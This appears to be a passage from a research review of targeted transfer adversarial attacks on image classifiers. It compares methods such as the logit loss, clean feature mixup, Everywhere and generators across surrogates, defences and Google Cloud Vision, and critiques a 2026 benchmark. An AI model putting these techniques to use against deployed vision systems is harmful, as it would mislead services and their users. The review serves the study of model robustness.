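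Tests on 1,000 classes suggest that pushing an image further toward the target class on the surrogate helps only under some conditions. In the 2016 study, the target class almost never transferred, even though the cross-entropy loss had stopped falling by the end of the search. At a fixed perturbation limit of 16/255, the logit loss, which keeps raising the target logit, did much better than cross-entropy on ordinary surrogates. But Zhao and colleagues found that raising κ in the margin loss helped only up to a point. High confidence is not strictly necessary, since the two-class examples from Ozbulak and colleagues transferred at a confidence of about 0.6. These results are most consistent with the view that extra pushing helps when it strengthens features that the victim shares, rather than features that only the surrogate uses.

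### Shared weaknesses in newer models

Targeted examples that succeed on the surrogate also rarely reach the target class on newer networks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made targeted examples on ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tested them on ConvNeXt and the transformers ViT and Swin. Projected gradient descent reached the target in 99.4% of attempts on ResNet-50 but never on the other three. The best of seven methods averaged 11.7%. The searches ran for only ten steps, which is very short for targeted transfer, so longer ones would probably do better.

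The study mainly found that adversarially trained models tend to share weaknesses. The researchers mapped whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss, reduce it or barely change it, then compared the maps across models. The maps of ordinary networks had almost nothing in common, as with the gradients in 2016, but those of adversarially trained networks overlapped, even between different designs. In the adversarially trained networks, the sensitive areas were concentrated on the main objects in the image.

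Untargeted transfer at 4/255 followed the same pattern. Examples made with projected gradient descent on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another 1.4% to 13.6% of the time. The victims were hard to fool even with full access to them, and these rates are 10% to 32% of what the same method achieved with that access. Examples rarely transferred in either direction between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, so having the same design does not ensure transfer.

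The pattern also held for systems that answer questions about images. The researchers kept the language model fixed and changed only the network that processes the image. Examples made with the ordinary image network fooled the versions with robust networks at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made with one robust version fooled another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, close to the same search's success rate of 12.8% to 13.8% on the version used to make the examples.

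All these comparisons between robust models count any wrong answer, so they show that the models are sensitive in similar places but not that they would assign the same target class. They are consistent with the 2021 finding about slightly robust surrogates, which another result supports more directly. At 16/255, untargeted examples made by projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained Swin fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. Examples made the same way on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 6.2% of the time.

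## Methods that make the target class carry over

The target class carries over to another model when the perturbation uses features that both models respond to. Most transfer methods are therefore designed to keep the search from relying on details specific to the surrogate, usually by randomly changing the image or the surrogate during the search. These methods have raised targeted transfer rates from a few per cent in 2016 to well over half on many pairs of ordinary ImageNet networks, but the rates almost never exceed 1% against adversarially trained networks.

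### Momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing

Three early methods each change one part of the signed-step search. Momentum steps along the signs of a running total of the scaled gradients:

g ← μg + ∇loss / ‖∇loss‖₁, then x ← Clip(x − α · sign(g))

With μ = 1, all the earlier gradients count equally, so a single unusual gradient rarely reverses the direction of the search.

Gradient smoothing replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of itself and the entries around it. If three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 2, an equal average gives the middle pixel about 1.3, so the attack now changes it in the same direction as its neighbours. Smoothing approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image, but needs only one gradient calculation.

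Random resizing changes the image's size by a random amount before each gradient calculation, then pads the image to a fixed size. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions helps at only some steps, so the search favours patterns that work at many sizes and positions.

Zhao and colleagues found that, of random resizing, smoothing and momentum, only resizing substantially improved targeted transfer when used alone, and combining all three worked best. They suggest that resizing helps more than smoothing because it draws new random values at every step, while the smoothing stays the same. Momentum makes the search more stable but doesn't direct it more accurately towards the target class.

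Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*: perturbations that work on many images may also work on many models. They made targeted perturbations on DenseNet-121 with and without the three methods, then added each perturbation to all the other images in the set. Every perturbation made with the three methods produced its target class on more of these images than its counterpart did. The comparison covers only two versions of the search, so it shows that the two properties occurred together, but not that one causes the other.

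### The 2021 turning point

Researchers had usually stopped targeted transfer searches after 20 steps or fewer, as they did for untargeted ones. In work presented at a conference in 2021, Zhao and colleagues combined the three methods and ran the search for up to 300 steps. These are the targeted success rates for examples made on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255:

| Victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
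|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| | Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| | Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| | Po+Trip | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| | Logit loss | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| | Po+Trip | 2.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| | Logit loss | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

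On DenseNet-121, the three losses had targeted success rates within 3 points of each other after 20 steps, but 30 points apart after 300. The logit loss benefits most from more steps because its gradient does not shrink as the target's probability rises. Earlier tests used too few steps to show this advantage, which made targeted transfer look much harder than it was.

The results also depended heavily on which network the examples were made on and which they were tested on. Inception-v3 assigned the target class to fewer than one in ten examples even after 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its unusual design may be responsible, but they did not test this. With the logit loss, VGG-16 assigned the target class to 62.7% of the examples made on ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 did so for only 11.2% of those made on VGG-16. ResNet and DenseNet have skip connections, which carry a layer's input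 past it unchanged, and the paper cites earlier evidence that these help transfer.

In a further experiment, the researchers started from a uniformly grey image, made one perturbation for each of the 1,000 classes, and added each perturbation to 1,000 photographs. With the logit loss, VGG-16 assigned the target class to 65.9% of the altered photographs and ResNet-50 to 22.8%, compared with 20.1% and 9.2% with cross-entropy. Many of the perturbations contained visible patterns of the target class. Each network was tested only on perturbations made with it, so the experiment is indirect evidence about transfer, but it fits the view that targeted transfer depends on larger, recognisable features that different models learn.

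### Mixing in features of clean images

A long search can still put most of its effort into a few features that happen to work on the surrogate. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, interfere with those features during the search. Their method, clean feature mixup, first runs a batch of unaltered images through the surrogate and stores the outputs of its deeper layers. At each later step, it blends some of the stored outputs into those of the altered image:

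f′ = (1 − a) · f + a · f_clean

Here f is a layer's output for the altered image, f_clean is a stored output, and a is a random number that differs between channels (the separate feature maps in a layer's output). If the altered image activates a feature at 10, the clean image activates it at 2, and a is 0.25, the surrogate passes 8 to the next layer. Each layer blends only some of the time, because blending at every layer would disrupt the network too much.

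The method shuffles the stored outputs within the batch, so f_clean can come from the unaltered version of the same photograph or from a different photograph. Blending in the first pulls the surrogate back towards the correct class, and blending in the second usually pulls it towards an unrelated class. A perturbation has to overcome both effects, which should make it use a wider range of the target class's features.

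Storing the clean features takes one extra forward pass for the whole search, and the blending needs little computation. Several other methods average gradients over many copies of the image at every step, which multiplies the computation the search needs.

### Making the target appear all over the image

Two models can also respond to different parts of the same image. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mapped the regions that contributed most to each model's score for the target class. For examples made on VGG-16 using cross-entropy, VGG-16's regions covered only 38% of ResNet-50's and 25% of Inception-v3's.

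Their remedy puts evidence of the target class in many parts of the image. At each step, the search divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and makes a separate image from each by filling the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then pushes all nine, along with the full image, towards the target class. Coverage rose to 65% for ResNet-50 and 50% for Inception-v3.

Wei and colleagues had tried a related idea in their self-universality method. It enlarges a random crop of the photograph, adds the same perturbation to the crop and the full image, and pushes both towards the target class. A second loss term favours perturbations that make the surrogate represent the two images similarly.

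Everywhere is added to other searches, so Zeng and colleagues tested it with six. The table gives average targeted success on Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Swin after 200 steps. The second surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained to resist very small perturbations (L2 norm up to 0.01).

| Search | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Slightly robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 38.6% | 46.0% |
| Logit loss with Everywhere | 49.7% | 55.9% |
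| Clean feature mixup | 60.9% | 64.9% |
| Clean feature mixup with Everywhere | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The gains overlap. The slightly robust surrogate adds 7 points with the plain logit loss, but only 1 point once the search uses both mixup and Everywhere. This may be because all three changes push the search towards the same shared features.

Everywhere also helped with the hardest targets. When Zeng and colleagues always aimed at the least likely class, adding Everywhere raised the success rate of clean feature mixup from 47.9% to 59.1% on the ordinary ResNet-50. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, because both versions ran for the same number of steps but the one with Everywhere processed ten images per step instead of one.

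### Results on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues also tested their examples on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service. It returned up to ten labels per image, each with a score of at least 50%. Its labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers counted an example as successful if the target class or something close in meaning appeared anywhere in the list.

The test used 100 images that the service had originally labelled correctly, and the adversarial examples were made on four networks at once. The target class appeared in the service's list of labels for 18 images with the logit loss, 8 with Po+Trip and 7 with cross-entropy. The correct class disappeared from the list for 51 images with the logit loss, 44 with Po+Trip and 51 with cross-entropy, so the losses differed much more in reaching the target than in causing an error.

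Zeng and colleagues later ran a similar test with the slightly robust ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. Success rates over 100 images were 6% for the logit loss, 11% with Everywhere added, 26% for clean feature mixup and 47% for mixup with Everywhere. Only comparisons within each study are reliable, because the two studies used different surrogates and the service may have changed in the years between them. The rates are also higher than they would be if the target had to come first, because a match anywhere in the list of labels counted as a success.

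### Ensembles and flatter surrogates

Using several surrogates, which Liu and colleagues found helpful in 2016, helps much more when the search runs for many steps. Zhao and colleagues used six related networks, treating each in turn as the victim and making examples on the other five. From 20 to 100 steps, the average success rate rose from 57.8% to 88.1% with the logit loss and from 51.6% to 87.7% with cross-entropy. Almost any reasonable loss works in this test, because each victim closely resembles some of the surrogates. When the researchers removed that similarity, the logit loss did much better than the other losses.

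Training or running several networks takes a lot of computation, so some methods are designed to get a similar effect from one. SASD-WS, which Wang and colleagues include in their 2026 review, retrains the surrogate to have a flatter loss landscape, meaning that small changes to its weights have less effect on its loss. Two networks trained on similar data can be thought of as having different weights for the same task, so an example that still works after small changes to one network's weights may be more likely to work on the other. SASD-WS also rescales the weights to approximate an ensemble of pruned networks, which are copies with some connections removed.

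Another method, MBA, fine-tunes one surrogate and samples many slightly different versions of its weights. It then searches for an adversarial example that works on average across these versions.

### Generators trained for a target class

All the methods so far run a new search for every image. A generator, a separate network trained to produce perturbations, needs only one pass per image. TTP trains its generator by passing perturbed photographs through the surrogate and comparing the outputs with those for real images of the target class. The generator learns to make the two sets of outputs match, both overall and in how similar neighbouring images are to one another.

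M3D trains the generator against two surrogate networks instead of one. In its theory, transfer depends on how well the perturbation works on the surrogates and on how much other models' outputs might differ from theirs. The generator therefore learns to make both surrogates predict the target class while keeping the difference between their outputs small.

TTP's main disadvantage is that each target class needs its own generator, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 generators per surrogate. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes later work that instead trains one generator for many classes, with the target class as an input. Some versions represent the target class as a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other class. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* points out that such a list carries no information about what the class means, so newer generators use a numerical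 representation of the class name instead. *AIM* (2025) gives the generator an example image of the target class.

A generator shared across target classes succeeds less often than separate generators. Over ten target classes and four victims, Zeng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 59.8% for TTP's separate generators and 47.3% for C-GSP, a single generator that covered all ten classes. The best search, clean feature mixup with Everywhere, reached 75.5% without training a generator.

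Searches also benefit more from additional surrogates than generators such as TTP do. With four ResNets as surrogates and a perturbation limit of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues reached the target on DenseNet-121 in 99.4% of attempts with the logit loss and 92.9% with TTP. Lowering the limit to 8/255 widened the gap, with success rates of 92.6% and 63.2%.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible dataset, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 steps for the searches. They tested the methods against eight standard models (four convolutional networks and four transformers) and five defences. ResNet-50 was the default surrogate.

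The published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate. The averages for the four transformers below are calculated from the review's individual results. L2T, in the last row, searches for the most useful combination of image transformations for each input. It was designed for untargeted attacks.

| Method | All 13 models | ResNet-50 | Four transformers | Adversarially trained model |
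|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 14.8% | 57.2% | 10.8% | 0.1% |
| Basic ensemble | 26.2% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Clean feature mixup | 37.7% | 99.1% | 42.4% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 41.3% | 99.8% | 49.1% | 0.2% |
| SASD-WS | 42.2% | 90.5% | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D | 46.8% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 56.6% | 100.0% | 73.7% | 0.2% |

Including surrogates in the average success rate can reverse the ranking of two methods. The basic ensemble averages 26.2% overall and the logit loss 14.8%, but the logit loss succeeds 18 times as often as the ensemble on the transformers. The ensemble's average comes almost entirely from four convolutional networks, and on three of them the ensemble reached the target at least 98.9% of the time.

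#### Results on the defences

HGD, which removes noise from an image before classifying it, was the weakest of the five defences. L2T reached the target on 86.8% of images against it, M3D on 80.2% and the logit loss on 32.6%. No method in the table exceeded 3.5% against the other four defences: the adversarially trained model, a classifier that averages its answers over noisy copies of the image, and two systems that try to clean the image first.

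An ordinary ResNet-50 may be a poor surrogate for an adversarially trained victim. Springer and colleagues had better results against such victims when the surrogate was also robust, but the review's targeted tests do not include that combination. The near-zero rates therefore show only that these methods fail with an ordinary surrogate.

#### The OPS results need checking

OPS, another method designed for untargeted attacks, has an average of 37.7%, the same as clean feature mixup. Its results on the defences look like misclassification rates:

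| Defence | OPS, listed as targeted | L2T, targeted | GRA, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 45.2% | 0.2% | 49.7% |
| HGD | 70.0% | 86.8% | 73.6% |
| Averaging over noisy copies | 36.3% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| NRP (image cleaning) | 48.8% | 2.7% | 75.4% |
| DiffPure (image cleaning) | 39.1% | 2.9% | 41.3% |

On four of the five defences, OPS scores about the same as GRA, one of the stronger untargeted methods in the same review. But on the seven standard models other than the surrogate, OPS scored only 13.0% to 34.3%, which is typical of a targeted method. It would be remarkable for a method to reach the target more often on strong defences than on undefended networks, so the simplest explanation is that the defence scores include any wrong answer. If the true targeted rates on the defences were zero, the average would fall to 19.3%. Settling the question would require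 rerunning the test.

#### Some of the review's conclusions do not match its tables

In the review's results, input transformations designed for untargeted attacks outperform those designed for targeted attacks on average, although the review states that the reverse is generally true. The untargeted designs average 30.4% even without OPS, compared with 20.7% for the four targeted designs. L2T also does at least as well as Everywhere on all 13 models.

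The review also concludes that changing a network's internal features consistently works better than changing the loss on its logits. Clean feature mixup fits that claim, but another feature-based method, FFT, averaged 13.3%, slightly below the logit loss's average.

#### How far the rates depend on the set-up

Zeng and colleagues tested several of the same methods with the same type of surrogate and the same limit, and some results are very different:

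| Method | Victim | Zeng and colleagues | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | VGG-16 | 61.9% | 22.8% |
| | Inception-v3 | 9.1% | 19.4% |
| | Swin | 13.4% | 10.5% |
| Self-universality | VGG-16 | 63.9% | 6.2% |
| | Inception-v3 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| | Swin | 21.3% | 4.3% |
| Clean feature mixup | VGG-16 | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| | Inception-v3 | 41.4% | 46.9% |
| | Swin | 41.5% | 46.0% |

Part of the difference may come from the newer ResNet-50 weights that the benchmark probably used. Random resizing may also matter, since Zeng and colleagues used it with every search, while the benchmark's default setting adds only momentum. Byun and colleagues include resizing in one version of clean feature mixup. If the benchmark used that version, this would help explain why mixup held up so much better than the other two. The logit loss's low benchmark score is therefore weak evidence against the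 loss itself.

The results for Everywhere are similarly hard to interpret, because it has to be combined with another search. In the benchmark, it reached the target on Inception-v3 in 44.5% of attempts. When Zeng and colleagues made examples on ResNet-50, it reached the target on Inception-v3 in 55.3% of attempts with clean feature mixup and at most 22.3% with any other search. The benchmark may therefore have combined Everywhere with mixup. If so, Everywhere's own contribution is its small lead over mixup alone.

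Each image in the dataset has its own assigned target class, so a full test of TTP would require a very large number of generators. The review does not report how many it used. If it tested only a few target classes, its scores for generators are not directly comparable with its scores for searches.

### Work since the benchmark

Most newer transfer studies still count any wrong answer as a success. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) changes the image at each step as if the camera had moved to a different viewpoint. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled eight models 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier method of the same kind. L2T reached 90.9% and OPS 93.2%, and adding the change of viewpoint raised each by about one percentage point.

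These results suggest that more varied transformations still help. But the results are a poor guide to targeted transfer, because OPS beat L2T here but did far worse than L2T on the undefended transformers in the targeted benchmark.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search among the internal codes of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. They report large gains on transformers, but again count any wrong answer as a success. Their method discourages changes above 16/255 but does not forbid them. The image quality they report for ResNet-50 corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255, so some pixel values must have exceeded the limit. These larger changes may account for part of the gain.

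Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, measured targeted transfer without limiting how much the picture could change. They used an image generator to place a second object in the background, then altered the whole picture so that ResNet-50 assigned it the target class. Without the extra object, other models ranked the target among their top five classes 2.2% of the time. An object from a different class that looked somewhat like the target raised this to between 3.0% and 7.2%, depending on how the researchers built the picture. An object from the target class itself raised it to between 34.2% and 55.1%.

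If a picture has a zebra in the background, a model that includes "zebra" in its top five has not necessarily made a mistake. When the researchers painted over the added object in 1,130 successful pictures, ResNet-50 no longer predicted the target class in 53% of them. Annotators nearly always picked the intended subject as the main content of the picture, but they may still have noticed the second object. The experiment supports the idea that recognisable features of the target carry over between models, but its rates cannot be compared with those for small perturbations.

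### Image-text models used as classifiers

CLIP, the image-text model that Springer and colleagues used as a victim model, can classify images without training on a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns each class name into a short description, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose description has a numerical representation closest to that of the image (*ATAC*, 2025).

Few targeted results exist for such models beyond the tests by Springer and colleagues. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) found that ImageNet classifiers can help an attack on CLIP that also queries CLIP itself, and that using more classifiers helped further. Because such an attack can correct its direction after each query, its success does not show how often an image made entirely on other models would be classified as the chosen target.

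### What the gains cost

Zhao and colleagues' 300-step search took about three seconds per image on a graphics card from 2016. The other methods add very different amounts of work:

| Method | Computation | Success on the four transformers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | One forward and one backward pass per step | 10.8% |
| Clean feature mixup | One extra forward pass in total, plus the blending | 42.4% |
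| Everywhere with nine blocks | Ten images per step | 49.1% |
| M3D | Training a generator, then one pass per image | 51.3% |
| L2T | A search for transformations as well as for the perturbation | 73.7% |

Clean feature mixup offers the largest gain relative to the computation it needs. Everywhere adds about 7 points in the benchmark for roughly ten times the computation, although it added 9 points to mixup in Zeng and colleagues' own tests. L2T has the highest success rate by a wide margin, but Liang and colleagues say that it and OPS need significantly more computation than methods with a single transformation. The benchmark does not include running times, so it is unclear how much of L2T's lead would remain if every method used the same amount of computation.

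Longer searches bring diminishing returns. With the logit loss on DenseNet-121, going from 20 to 100 steps added 34 points, and going from 100 to 300 added another 9. Training a generator becomes worthwhile when a tester needs a very large number of examples for a few target classes. For 1,000 images with many different targets, it would take far more work than running the searches.
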